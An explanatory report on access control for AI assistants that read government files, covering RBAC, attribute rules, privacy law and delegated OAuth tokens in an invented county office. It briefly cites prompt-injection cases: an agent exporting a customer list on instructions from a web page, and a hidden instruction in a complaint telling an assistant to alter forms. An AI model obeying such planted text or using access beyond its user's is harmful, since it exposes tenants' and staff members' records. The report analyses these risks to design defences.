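# Role-based access controls for AI tools that read government files on a staff member's behalf

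## What changes when an AI tool reads government files for a member of staff

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a way to decide who may use which files on a computer system. An office defines roles, such as intake clerk or housing inspector, gives each role permissions, and assigns staff to the roles. Staff get permissions only through their roles. Many government staff now also use an AI assistant to find, read and summarise files. The assistant is a program built on a language model (software that reads and writes text). Because it opens files on a staff member's behalf, the office has to decide whose permissions apply.

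Without an AI assistant, a clerk has to know that a file exists, or guess where it is, and then open and read it. An assistant can search every file it has access to at once and return a paragraph that draws on several the clerk has never seen. Access settings may have been wrong for years and done little harm because nobody came across the files, but they begin to matter once an assistant can find those files. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a guidance page for health and care organisations on Microsoft's assistant, tells staff that the tool may bring up data they should not have access to or did not know they could access.

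### Assistants in government offices in 2026

Microsoft's planning guide for Australian government agencies describes several forms of Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, where it summarises documents and email, recaps meetings and drafts text. Copilot Chat is a chat window that Microsoft recommends to agencies mainly as a better way to search the web. Copilot agents are assistants for particular tasks, some with many steps, and they can reach data outside Microsoft 365 through add-ons called connectors. Other sources use "agent" more loosely, for any assistant that can take actions as well as answer questions.

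The largest deployment with an official figure is in the English health service. In June 2026, NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* announced Microsoft 365 Copilot for 505,000 clinicians and support staff, with the rollout expected to reach them by October. iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* counted around 29,000 paid Copilot licences across the 67 Australian federal bodies that had answered a senator's question. More than 1,300 other bodies had not yet answered, so the total is probably higher. Local governments are also buying licences. Government Technology reported that Grand Traverse County, which has roughly 580 employees, decided to request 100 additional licences.

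The United States instead counts uses of AI. The White House budget office listed 3,611 across 56 federal agencies for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies compile these lists themselves, and the think tank Brookings, in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), attributes part of the growth to clearer reporting instructions. Brookings also reports different figures, 41 agencies and a rise of 69%, which suggests the totals are imprecise. The list ranges from benefits processing to the triage of threats at FBI field offices, so it is a poor guide to how many officials have an assistant that reads their files, and licence counts are a closer measure.

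Some offices don't connect their AI assistant to their files. iTnews found that Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office has five licences for Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and that staff use them without any connection to the office's data or systems. A tool used this way can disclose only what someone has typed or pasted into it. The difficulties begin when an office connects the assistant to its records.

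### Who may read a government file

Under the UK government's *Guidance on the information asset owner role*, updated in October 2025, each body of information in the civil service has a named owner, usually a senior civil servant, with authority over who can access it, how they use it, and when the office disposes of it. The owner can delegate the daily work but stays accountable for it. The owner should also make sure that an AI service has been assessed before it gets access to the information. If the data are personal, that includes considering whether anyone has carried out a data protection impact assessment, a study of the risks to the people the data describe.

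Software then has to apply that decision to each request. *Assessment of Access Control Systems* (Hu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 2006), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separates the policy, which sets out who may have what information and under what circumstances, from the mechanism, which grants or refuses each request for access. Either can be wrong even when the other is right.

Take an invented county office that holds 100,000 files. Its intake clerk, who records complaints from the public, may read 4,000 of them. Its housing inspector, who visits the buildings, may read 2,500. The office also holds personnel records and a sealed complaint that names an informant, a tenant who reported a landlord on the promise that the name would stay secret. Neither the clerk nor the inspector may read any of these. For four of the files, the office's policy looks like this:

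| | Intake form, 14 Alder Street | Inspection report, 14 Alder Street | Sealed complaint, 14 Alder Street | A colleague's personnel record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake clerk | read, edit | none | none | none |
| Housing inspector | read | read, edit | none | none |

A permission is a right to do one thing to one file or class of files. Reading the intake form, editing it, and reading the inspection report are therefore three separate permissions. An access control matrix shows everyone's permissions in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each file. In a real office most of the grid is blank (the clerk's row would be empty in 96,000 of 100,000 columns), so systems seldom store it in one piece. Many store it by column, so that each file has an access control list of the people who may use it and what each may do with it.

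Lists of individual names are laborious to maintain. When the clerk leaves, somebody has to replace the clerk's name with the successor's on 4,000 lists. If the lists name the role of intake clerk instead, an administrator only has to change who holds that role. Hu and colleagues give this as the main practical advantage of roles. Roles can also contain other roles, so a senior inspector's role includes all of an inspector's permissions.

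A role can still grant more access than the job requires. Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program holds only the permissions its task requires. Hu and colleagues write that an organisation applies the principle by identifying what the job involves, working out the smallest set of permissions that will do, and confining the user to that set. The US federal security control on least privilege, as reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, covers users "or processes acting on behalf of users", which includes an assistant that fetches files for a clerk.

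Need to know is the rule that an official may see a record only if their duties require it, whatever their rank or clearance. The head of the county office outranks the inspector, but that does not entitle them to the informant's name. The rule also applies where the access control list grants access, so an inspector whose role covers 2,500 files should not open the one about a neighbour out of curiosity.

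These controls have a limit that predates AI. Someone who is allowed to read a file can usually copy its contents into a new file and share the copy with anyone, and the owner of the original may never find out. Hu and colleagues count this among the inherent weaknesses of systems in which a file's owner decides who sees it. An AI assistant that writes summaries routinely puts content from existing files into new text.

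### From the question to the answer

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft for public comment by NIST staff (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes the general pattern of an assistant that can act. The assistant takes in instructions, fetches further material based on them, processes what it finds, may take some action, and returns a response. It may fetch more material several times before it answers, while simpler assistants search only once. In either case, access can be checked at several points, and which of them the office uses makes a great deal of difference.

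Suppose the clerk asks the assistant, "What do we have on 14 Alder Street?" The clerk has signed in, so the system can establish who is asking, but it also needs to pass that identity on to the file store. If the assistant uses its own login, the file store can check only the assistant's identity, not the clerk's. If the assistant instead acts under the clerk's identity, the records don't distinguish the assistant's actions from the clerk's. Hu and colleagues give the example of a program that Bob writes for Ann. When Ann runs it, it inherits her identity and destroys her files, and the records show that Ann did it. Booth and colleagues therefore want systems to distinguish an agent's identity from a human's and to link the two.

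A separate program has usually gone through the files beforehand, cut the text into passages and stored these in an index, so the assistant does not have to read 100,000 files every time someone asks a question. Many such indexes match by meaning as well as by word, so a search for "mould" can turn up a passage about damp walls. The indexing program has to be able to read every file it covers, so the office can also control access when the index is built. It can leave the sealed complaint out, and it can store each file's access list next to its passages for later use. NHS England tells patients that health organisations will review what they hold before they start using Copilot and will move information that the tool should not reach.

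Next, the search index returns the passages that best fit the clerk's question. If they are ranked only by relevance, the sealed complaint might come first because it is all about 14 Alder Street. A permission filter can then check each match against what the clerk may read, keeping the intake form and removing the inspection report and the sealed complaint. If the assistant searches several times, the filter needs to run each time.

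The assistant then gives the model the remaining passages and the question. Engineers call the whole step, from searching the index to handing over the passages, retrieval. The model composes its answer from whatever text it has received, so if that text includes the informant's name, only the model's own behaviour or some screening of the finished answer can prevent the clerk from seeing it. A filter that works before retrieval ends has an easier job, because it only has to compare a user with a list, not judge whether a sentence reveals someone's identity.

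Finally, the clerk receives a paragraph, often with links to the files behind it. If the clerk clicks a link, the file store runs its ordinary check and refuses access to anyone without permission. This protects the file, but not a sentence from it that is already on the screen. The answer is also a new record with its own location and readers. According to NHS England, Copilot stores prompts and responses in the user's mailbox. The access list on the original file's folder may not apply there.

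### A simple rule and its two disappointments

The natural rule is that the assistant should read only files that the person asking could open. In the county office, the same program could then read at most 4,000 files for the clerk and 2,500 for the inspector. An assistant that reads the sealed complaint for someone who could not open it breaks the rule, even if it leaves the complaint out of its answer.

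Idaho ITS, the state's technology office, tells staff that Copilot follows the sharing rules already in force for email and shared folders, and draws only on documents they have permission to access. NHS England says much the same about information held in Microsoft's applications. Both accounts describe how the product is supposed to work and include no test of whether it does.

Role-based access controls can fail when the AI tool has wider access than its user. An office in a hurry may give the assistant one login that can read all 100,000 files and rely on it to decide what to tell each person. If a clerk is allowed to read only 4,000 of those files, every question the clerk asks still runs with access to the other 96,000. Security engineers have long called a program a "confused deputy" when someone gets it to use its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

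The rule can also expose too much even when the assistant follows it perfectly, because the user may have wider access than the job needs, which administrators call oversharing. The county's policy allows the clerk 4,000 files, but the clerk may be able to open more. For example, someone may have shared the personnel folder with the whole county office and forgotten about it. The clerk may never have looked inside, but the assistant will search it along with everything else, so a question about who is covering the front desk in August may bring back the reason for a colleague's medical leave. To limit what Copilot uses, NHS England therefore requires that each person's account can reach only information relevant to their duties.

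## Turning a job into a set of permissions

To limit an account to a person's duties, an office must first list those duties and the files they require. The vendor of an AI assistant does not do this. Under Microsoft's division of responsibilities for Copilot, the agency configures access and the platform enforces the settings. RBAC, whose main definitions date from the 1990s, gives the office a standard way to record its decisions.

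In 1992, US security criteria recognised two kinds of access control. Mandatory controls, mostly military, compared a document's classification with the reader's clearance. Discretionary controls let users decide who else could open the files they controlled. In *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that discretionary controls suited civilian agencies badly because the agency owns the information its staff work with. In their proposed system, administrators assign people to roles under the organisation's rules, and users cannot hand their permissions to each other. A doctor who may prescribe medicine, for example, has no authority to pass that right to a nurse. Office software today often mixes role-based and discretionary control. An administrator defines groups of staff, but anyone who creates a document can usually share it.

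### Users, roles and sessions

Ferraiolo and Kuhn set out three rules. People can act on the system only in a role. They can take on only roles that an administrator has authorised for them. In a role, they can do only what an administrator has authorised for it. Under the last rule, authorisation is necessary but may not be sufficient, so an office can give a trainee the supervisor's role and still withhold some of what supervisors normally do.

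Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, developed a more general model, which the later US standard follows closely. It has four sets: users (U), roles (R), permissions (P) and sessions (S). Two relations connect them. User assignment (UA) records which users hold which roles, and permission assignment (PA) records which permissions belong to which roles. One person can hold several roles, and several roles can include the same permission. A session starts when someone signs in, and during it they can switch on some or all of their roles. What they may do in a session s is then:

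permissions(s) = ⋃ { p | (p, r) ∈ PA }, taken over every role r that is active in s

The symbol ⋃ stands for union, which combines the permissions of all the active roles and counts each one once. Suppose an employee of the county office works as an intake clerk on Mondays and a payroll officer on Fridays. The clerk's role covers 4,000 files. The payroll role covers 700, of which 600 are personnel records and 100 are office procedures that the clerk's role also covers. With both roles active, the employee can read 4,000 + 700 − 100 = 4,600 files. With only the clerk's role active, the employee can read 4,000 files, none of them personnel records.

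Sandhu and colleagues say sessions support least privilege because people can leave a powerful role switched off until they need it. This is more useful with an assistant that searches everything it can reach. On a Monday, a question about a tenant named Garcia would not bring back the pay record of a colleague named Garcia. In the basic model, though, users choose which roles to activate. If the software switches on every role at sign-in, the Monday search covers all 4,600 files.

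The US standard, ANSI's *Information Technology* (2004), contains the same formula. The current edition is INCITS's *Information technology* (2012), which the standards committee reaffirmed in 2022. In the 2004 text, the formula covers the roles active in one session, but the explanation beside it covers the roles active across all of a user's sessions. On the second reading, a question asked in the clerk's window could draw on personnel records because the employee also has the payroll window open. An office that relies on sessions to limit its assistant should find out which reading its software follows.

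For simplicity, Sandhu et al. and ANSI both define a user as a human being. Both mention that the definition could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents" but do not develop the idea.

A role joins a list of users to a list of permissions, whereas a group is only a list of users. Sandhu and colleagues suggest that both of a role's lists should be about equally easy to look up. In Unix, an administrator can see at once who belongs to a group but generally has to search the whole file tree to learn what the group can open. A county office may likewise have a group called Intake Clerks and no quick way to tell whether its members can read 4,000 files or 40,000.

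### Seniority and separation of duties

A senior role, such as senior inspector, inherits the permissions of the roles it contains. If inheritance simply followed rank, the head of the county office would inherit the right to read the sealed complaint and learn the informant's name. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, permissions only grant access, so the office cannot give the head a permission that denies access to that file. The office can instead put the right to read sealed complaints into what they call a private role, which no senior role inherits, and assign that role to an investigator who deals with informants. The right to read ordinary case files stays in the normal investigator role, whose permissions the head still inherits.

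Separation of duties prevents one person from completing a sensitive task alone. A static rule forbids anyone to hold certain combinations of roles. ANSI defines such a rule as a set of roles and a number n, where nobody may hold n or more roles from the set. For example, an organisation might divide purchasing into four roles and forbid anyone to hold three of them. A dynamic rule lets someone hold conflicting roles but not use them together. In ANSI's example, a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor has to close the cash drawer before switching roles. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe a finer version, in which a person may initiate and authorise payments but may not authorise one they initiated. The software has to check the user's identity as well as their role to enforce this.

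Suppose the county's inspectors write reports and its senior inspectors approve fines based on them. A static rule against holding both roles would conflict with the hierarchy, because every senior inspector inherits the inspector's role. The ANSI standard applies static rules to inherited roles as well, so the office could not have both the rule and the hierarchy. Sandhu and colleagues think such a conflict may sometimes be acceptable and leave the choice to the organisation. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's version works better here because it lets a senior inspector do both jobs but not approve a fine based on their own report.

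All these rules assume that each person has one login. If somebody has two, the system treats them as two people and the separation of duties fails. Separation of duties deals mainly with actions such as approving and paying, so it matters more for an assistant that can act than for one that only reads.

### Permissions for the clerk and the inspector

To design a role, an administrator works out which permissions each duty requires. The intake clerk has two main duties. The first is recording complaints from the public, which requires permission to create and edit intake forms. The second is telling callers the status of their complaints. Because a caller may ask about a complaint that a colleague recorded, this requires permission to read every intake form. The form shows whether an inspection has taken place, so the clerk does not need to open the inspection report.

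The housing inspector visits buildings and writes up the results. The inspector needs to read the intake forms that the office has referred for inspection, and to read and edit inspection reports. The inspector needs to know what is wrong with a building but not who reported it, so when a complaint is sealed, the office can pass on the address and the defect and withhold the name. Both employees need the office's written procedures.

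| Class of file | Number of files | Intake clerk | Housing inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake forms not referred for inspection | 2,900 | read, edit | none |
| Intake forms referred for inspection | 1,000 | read, edit | read |
| Inspection reports | 1,400 | none | read, edit |
| Office procedures | 100 | read | read |
| Everything else, including sealed complaints and personnel records | 94,600 | none | none |

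This gives the clerk 4,000 readable files and the inspector 2,500. The permission assignment needs only nine entries, five for the clerk's role and four for the inspector's. Listing the same policy file by file would take 11,800 separate permissions to read or edit. The shorter list depends on staff saving files in the right folders. If someone saves a sealed complaint in the folder for intake forms, the clerk's role covers it and the assistant can find it.

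Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) write in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that designing roles for a whole organisation could take many months. Most of that work comes at the start. Sandhu and colleagues cite a NIST study of 28 organisations, which indicated that a role's permissions change more slowly than the people who hold it. They acknowledge that a security officer can still use the model to set up roles that violate least privilege.

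### Where roles are too coarse

The county has five districts, and each inspector works in one. If the 2,400 case files in the inspector's role are spread evenly, each district has 480. With the 100 procedures, an inspector needs 580 files, but the role gives access to 2,500.

The clerk's role is too coarse in a different way. Clerks need to read every intake form to answer callers, but they should edit only the complaints on their own caseload. Even the read permission allows more than the job requires. It lets a clerk open a neighbour's intake form out of curiosity as well as when the neighbour calls, because the role, file and permission are the same in both cases and only the purpose differs.

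An office that controls access only through roles could create a separate role for every combination of conditions. Two jobs, five districts, eight caseloads and three purposes (answering a caller, working on a case and preparing statistics) would make 2 × 5 × 8 × 3 = 240 roles. Treating evenings differently from office hours would double the number to 480. These are upper limits because some combinations would never occur, but an administrator would have to maintain a role for each one that did. Kuhn and colleagues call this growth a "role explosion" and write that it can produce thousands of roles in large organisations.

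Attributes avoid most of it. An attribute is a fact about the person, the file or the moment that an access rule can test. In attribute-based access control, as Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it for US federal agencies, the system decides each request by comparing such facts with a policy. The county could keep its two roles and add three rules:

- An inspector may open a case file only if the district on the file matches the inspector's own.
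- A clerk may edit an intake form only if the case is on that clerk's caseload.
- The purpose of the request must be one that the office allows for the role.

The district rule stays the same when the county adds districts. But every case file has to list the correct district, and someone has to keep the caseloads up to date, because a wrong attribute gives wrong access just as a wrong role does.

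Kuhn and colleagues work through a larger case with ten true-or-false attributes. These have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so in the worst case an organisation would need 1,024 roles, or 1,024 rules if it used attributes alone. Suppose four attributes are fairly stable, such as position or office location, and six change often, such as the time of day. If the organisation builds roles from the first four and rules from the other six, it needs at most 2⁴ = 16 roles and 2⁶ = 64 rules.

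Kuhn and colleagues also explain why an organisation might not want to replace roles altogether. Rules based on attributes are quick to write but hard to review. An administrator can look up what a role allows an employee to read, but with attributes may have to run a large set of rules in exactly the order the system applies them. They warn that this can make it impossible to determine the risk attached to a particular job.

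One of the combinations they describe lets attributes take permissions away from a role but never add any. If P is the set of permissions from the user's active roles and A is the set the attribute rules allow, the user gets P ∩ A, the permissions in both sets. For the county inspector, P covers 2,500 files and P ∩ A covers 580. This seems the best arrangement for an office with an AI assistant, because it sets an upper limit that anyone can check. Whatever happens to the attribute rules, an assistant that respects the inspector's role cannot read more than 2,500 files for that inspector. It is less flexible than using attributes alone. A rule can let an inspector cover for a colleague in another district, since the role already includes those files, but no rule can give a clerk an inspection report in an emergency.

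Purpose is the hardest attribute to use because software cannot detect it. A clerk can select "answering a caller" from a list when nobody has called. The office can make a false answer riskier by asking for a detail it can check, such as a case number or the time of the call. An AI assistant makes the problem harder because it can open dozens of files to answer a single question, and the stated purpose may fit only some of them.

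Some offices must still apply rules about purpose. Patients in England can opt out of having their confidential information used for research and planning. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot information governance guidance for information governance professionals*, last edited in May 2026, applies this opt-out to what the assistant may summarise. If a research project uses confidential patient information without consent under a special legal permission, staff must make sure Copilot excludes patients who have opted out. They may still use Copilot to write one of those patients a letter about an appointment. The employee and the patient can be the same in both cases, so a role cannot express the rule.

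### What the law counts as a need

The law limits how widely an office can draw its roles. The US Privacy Act bars a federal agency from disclosing a record about someone without that person's written consent unless one of twelve exceptions applies. One exception covers the agency's own officers and employees "who have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". According to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), courts ask whether the recipient needs the record, and the discloser's authority is not enough to justify the disclosure. By the same reasoning, an assistant's own right to read a file would not justify showing its contents to an employee who does not need them.

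Courts have read the exception broadly by treating a whole department as a single agency, so the FBI can pass records to federal prosecutors because both belong to the Department of Justice. Most courts in the *Overview* that considered the question also let contractors receive records when doing an agency employee's work, although one court in 1983 decided the opposite. An agency could therefore satisfy the rule on outside disclosure and still have to decide which of its thousands of employees need a given file.

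Judges have disagreed about whether leaving a file open to colleagues counts as disclosing it. The White House budget office's 1975 guidelines treated granting access as disclosure, but the federal appeals court in Washington has generally required that someone retrieve the record. In 2008 a New York court rejected a claim based only on records being accessible to other people in an office. In 2010 a Washington court let an employee proceed with a claim that a manager had put records about her disability on a server open to other federal employees and the public. None of these cases involved AI assistants, but if retrieval is the test, an assistant could create legal exposure by retrieving a file that nobody had opened before.

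The county office is not a federal agency, so the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure do not bind it. But some federal rules apply to data wherever it is held. Agencies at every level of government that receive federal tax information must meet the conditions in the IRS's *Publication 1075*. A draft revision for 2026 links its least-privilege control to need to know and adds a section on the use of tax information in AI systems. It also reprints the federal penalties for unauthorised inspection of tax returns, which apply to viewing information as well as disclosing it. The IRS applies need to know to its own employees too. A memo published by Tax Notes extends the agency's access policy to systems, paper and electronic files, and email, "even if technology does not prevent access".

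Under federal regulations, access to criminal history records depends even more on purpose. Criminal justice agencies may use the records for criminal justice, and other bodies may use them for listed purposes, such as employment or licensing checks that a law authorises. A police records officer whose role includes access to the database therefore may not look up a tenant as a favour to the housing office. Role-based permissions can keep the housing inspector out of the database, but they cannot block the officer's forbidden searches while allowing the permitted ones.

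UK and EU data protection law allows an organisation to process only the personal data that its stated purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation. Article 25 of both the UK and EU versions of the General Data Protection Regulation applies this principle to default settings, including how many people can access the data. An office would find it hard to defend letting all staff open every case file by default for convenience.

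NHS England defines minimisation as Copilot using only the data strictly necessary for its task, which depends on three conditions. The organisation's role-based access controls must limit each account's access to what its holder's duties require. Staff must use Copilot only for approved tasks and write specific, narrow prompts. The organisation must review or delete records that have passed their retention period. To meet these conditions, NHS England recommends checking the security settings, training staff to manage permissions, and regularly auditing access and retention. It also warns that organisations on its shared system may be able to find each other's files. An earlier version of this guidance on NHS England's site had the same wording on minimisation and was reviewed by a working group that includes the UK's data protection regulator.

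The RBAC condition limits an account to the files a person's duties require, which are usually many more than one task requires. A clerk who asks about 14 Alder Street may need two files but has a role that covers 4,000. NHS England leaves it to the employee to close most of that gap by asking a narrow question. A narrow question makes the assistant likely to retrieve less, but it depends on the employee's care and does not limit what the assistant can read. Attribute rules on caseload and purpose could close part of the gap without relying on how the employee words a request.

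### The case for wider sharing

Other policies push agencies to open their records. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "information silos". The order directs agency heads to give designated federal officials full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records, as far as the law allows, to find waste, fraud and abuse. It also calls for more sharing between agencies and for federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money.

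The main argument for the order is that some problems are invisible from inside one agency. An agency can keep paying a benefit to someone whom another agency has recorded as dead. Two programmes can pay for the same service without either one's files showing it. Restrictive rules can also keep information from officials who would use it well. The Department of Justice describes a case in which a Social Security employee told California's child protection service the exact mental illness of a suspected child abuser. The agency asked the court to recognise an exception because of the importance of detecting child abuse. The court refused in 2006, holding that Congress had passed the Privacy Act to limit exactly this kind of sharing between government agencies and that state policy could not create an exception.

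RBAC does not settle this argument. Sandhu and colleagues describe their model as policy neutral, and a system can enforce a role covering every record in an agency as exactly as one covering 580. However, a broad role is more dangerous with an assistant, because it can search all those records for any name the official types in.

Agencies can often share more data without creating a role that broad. A check for duplicate payments needs only a name, a date of birth and an amount from every record, not the medical notes or the caseworker's comments. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, a permission can be as narrow as one field of one record, so an agency could let a matching program read those three fields and give an investigator the full file only where two payments match. The 2014 guide by Hu and colleagues also presents attributes as a way for organisations to share more information while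 keeping control of it. Narrow permissions would not help the child protection worker, who quickly needed the most sensitive part of a single file. In cases like that, legislators have to decide whether the official may have the record at all before an administrator can give a role access to it.

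## Passing the staff member's authority to the tool

A role gives permissions to the clerk, but the assistant opens the files, so the file store has to determine whose authority the assistant is using. The assistant can log in as the clerk, which engineers call impersonation. It can log in as itself through a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program and has its own permissions. Or it can log in as itself and show that it is acting for the clerk, which is called delegation.

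The choice affects how many files the assistant can read to answer a question. Suppose the county office has approved its assistant for 12,000 files because inspectors and permit staff use it as well as clerks. The clerk may read 4,000 files, including 3,200 of the assistant's 12,000.

| Arrangement | Identity the file store receives | Permissions that apply | Files the clerk's question can reach |
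|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | the clerk | the clerk's | 4,000 |
| Service account | the assistant | the assistant's | 12,000 |
| Delegation | the assistant, acting for the clerk | those that both hold | at most 3,200 |

### Impersonation, service accounts and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a January 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation as a program having a user's rights within defined limits, where other systems cannot tell the two apart. An assistant that impersonates the clerk cannot open the sealed complaint or the personnel records, because the file store runs the same check as it would for the clerk. Impersonation is also easy to set up, since the file store needs no changes.

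The main drawback is that the records attribute the tool's actions to the staff member. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a security blog post, gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list at two in the morning, following instructions on a web page. Every log shows an employee making a permitted export, and nothing indicates that a program did it unattended.

Under the standard, an office can limit impersonation to certain files, a short period or a single use. An assistant could hold a credential that covers 40 files but still identifies only the clerk. In practice, people often hand over far more access. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, says it has quickly become common for people to give agents their own passwords. It also warns that agents running on a staff member's own computer, under that person's account,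 can impersonate the user and use nearly everything the user can.

With a service account, the file store can identify the program making a request but not the staff member it is for. Every request has access to the same 12,000 files, including 8,800 that the clerk may not read. The next section covers the harm this can do. The assistant can keep its own record of who asked what, but the file store's log has only the assistant's name.

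Service accounts often rely on an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program presents with each request. According to the NIST post, such a key doesn't prove who is presenting it, so anyone who finds it can use it. People leave these keys in configuration files and logs. A service account still makes sense for work that isn't done on a user's behalf, such as building the search index overnight.

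Jones and colleagues define delegation as a user giving a program some of their rights while the program keeps its own identity, with everyone understanding that it acts as the user's representative. The file store can then apply separate limits to the staff member and the tool, and its log can show that the tool opened a file for the staff member.

Fisher and Galluzzo favour this arrangement. In the NIST post they write that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to and limited by the identity of the person or system operating them. According to Darinor, the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, had already called in October 2025 for agents to act by delegation instead of impersonating users. Darinor thinks most agent systems still impersonate their users.

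### A delegated request from sign-in to expiry

OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets a program use someone's data in another system without having their password. The program presents an access token, a short digital credential that an authorization server issued. The token exchange standard extends OAuth so that a program can trade one token for another. The county's assistant uses this exchange to get its own token for the clerk's files.

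At 10:00 the clerk signs in to the county's authorization server and opens the assistant. The server issues a token that identifies the clerk and works only with the assistant. At 10:02 the clerk opens the case file on Mill Court, an apartment block where 40 tenants have complained about damp, and asks the assistant when the complaints began.

The assistant can't use the first token at the file store, so it asks the authorization server for a second one. Its request has four main parts:

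- The subject token identifies the person on whose behalf the assistant is asking. Here it is the clerk's token from 10:00.
- The actor token identifies the assistant.
- The audience is the system where the assistant wants to use the new token, in this case the file store.
- The scope is what the assistant wants to do there, which is to read the Mill Court case.

The server checks both tokens and applies the office's policy. It might refuse, for example because the office has not approved the assistant for the clerk's department. It can also grant less than the assistant requested, but then its reply has to list what it granted. If it agrees, it issues a token that looks like this in simplified form:

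| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | county-sign-in | The server that issued the token |
| sub | intake-clerk-07 | The person whose authority the assistant is using |
| act.sub | file-assistant | The program that is using it |
| aud | county-file-store | The system that should accept the token |
| scope | read, case Mill Court | What the assistant may do there |
| exp | 10:07 | When the token stops working |

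A real token gives the time as a number of seconds and usually has a digital signature that lets the file store detect changes to the token.

Software that supports token exchange may still use impersonation instead of delegation. The standard requires a subject token but not an actor token, and the authorization server decides whether the new token identifies both the clerk and the tool. If the server leaves out the "act" field, the result is impersonation. Jones and colleagues also warn against letting unidentified programs make exchanges, because anyone who stole the clerk's token could then exchange it for others.

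The assistant next sends the new token to the file store with its request. The file store checks the token's signature, audience and time. It then has to look up what the clerk and the assistant may each read, because the token contains their names but not their permissions. The standard leaves this step to whoever runs the system. If the file store looks only at the "sub" field, it will treat the request as the clerk's own and the assistant's limits will have no effect.

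A token's scope can be too broad when it covers more than one system. Suppose the assistant needs to read case files and edit the clerk's calendar. If it requests one token with "read" and "edit" permissions for both the file store and the calendar, it gets all four combinations, including the right to edit case files. Using a separate token for each system would avoid this.

The token expires at 10:07. The standard recommends that the server state how long a token will last but sets no maximum. Its examples use lifetimes of one minute and thirty minutes. A short lifetime matters because many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Fisher and Galluzzo recommend narrow tokens that only one system will accept. The NIST post also mentions an extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes a stolen token harder to use by requiring the program to prove it is the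 rightful holder. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

Expiry also matters because the exchange doesn't link the two tokens. If an administrator cancels the clerk's first token at 10:03, the assistant's token may keep working until 10:07 unless the office has built a way to pass on the cancellation. The standard allows such a mechanism but doesn't provide one. A file store that looks up the clerk's permissions at every request would at least detect whether the clerk had lost the role.

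### The intersection rule

With delegation, the office can apply three limits to each request. Let U be the set of permissions the user holds, T the set the office has approved for the tool, and S the set that falls within the task's scope. The effective permission E, which is what the assistant can do in that request, is then:

E = U ∩ T ∩ S

E is the set of permissions found in all three sets. The token standard provides the names and the scope but not this rule, which follows from least privilege. Like the earlier rule for attributes, it can only remove permissions.

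In the county office, U includes permission to read 3,900 intake forms and 100 office procedures, a total of 4,000 files. T includes permission to read 12,000 files. The office has left 800 older intake forms out of T because nobody has checked the scans for informants' names. The clerk and the assistant may therefore both read the other 3,100 intake forms and the 100 procedures, a total of 3,200 files. The remaining 8,800 files in T are 1,400 inspection reports and 7,400 building permits.

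The Mill Court case has 46 files: 40 intake forms, five inspection reports and one sealed complaint. When the task's scope is this case, the calculation goes as follows:

| Limits applied | Files the assistant can read |
|---|---|
| User only (U) | 4,000 |
| User and tool (U ∩ T) | 3,200 |
| User, tool and task (U ∩ T ∩ S) | 40 |

The assistant cannot read the five inspection reports because the clerk may not read them. It also cannot read the sealed complaint, which is in neither U nor T. If the office has referred the whole case for inspection and the housing inspector asks the same question, the assistant can read 45 files, because the inspector's role covers the five reports as well as the referred forms. The tool and the task are the same for both users, so the difference comes from U.

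The rule also limits what the assistant can do to a file. The clerk may edit intake forms, but the office has approved the assistant only for reading, so E contains no permission to edit. If a complaint contains a hidden instruction to change the other forms and the assistant tries to follow it, the file store will refuse the change.

Each of the three limits partly protects the office from mistakes in the others. If the office later approves the assistant for 10,000 payroll records so that payroll staff can use it, the assistant can still read no more than 3,200 files for the clerk. If someone shares the personnel folder with the whole office by mistake, the clerk can open it, and an assistant impersonating the clerk could too. Under the three limits, the assistant can't read the folder for the clerk because personnel records are not in T.

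But somebody has to maintain T. The simplest way may be to give the assistant a role, as if it were another member of staff. Spruce Systems (2026), a company that makes digital identity software, proposed something similar in comments to NIST. Each agent would have a unique identifier and run in an environment that limits it to a defined set of capabilities.

### When the task needs files the user may not read

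Answering some legitimate questions requires data from files that the person asking isn't allowed to open. Suppose the head of the office asks the clerk to find out how many days tenants wait, on average, between a complaint and the first inspection. The answer depends on dates in 1,400 inspection reports, and the clerk isn't allowed to read any of them. Under the intersection rule, the assistant can't calculate the average, even though the figure would reveal nothing about an individual tenant.

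The assistant can also give a wrong answer instead of none. If the clerk asks how many complaints the office has on file, the assistant can count only 3,100 intake forms. The office has 3,900, plus the sealed complaints, so the answer would be at least a fifth too low. The clerk might pass it on without realising that anything was missing. An assistant that works under the intersection rule should therefore warn users that its counts cover only the files it can read for them.

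If the assistant switches to a service account whenever someone asks for statistics, access depends on what the language model classifies as statistics. A clerk who asked for "the average" at one address could then get the details of a single inspection.

A safer solution is a separate program that runs a fixed list of reports. The office gives the clerk permission to run the report on waiting times, and gives the program its own account, which can read the dates in the inspection reports. The assistant asks the program for the report on the clerk's behalf and receives only the average. The intersection rule still applies to that request, because permission to run the report has to be in U, T and S. When the program reads the files, it acts on its own behalf, which Jones and colleagues treat as neither impersonation nor delegation.

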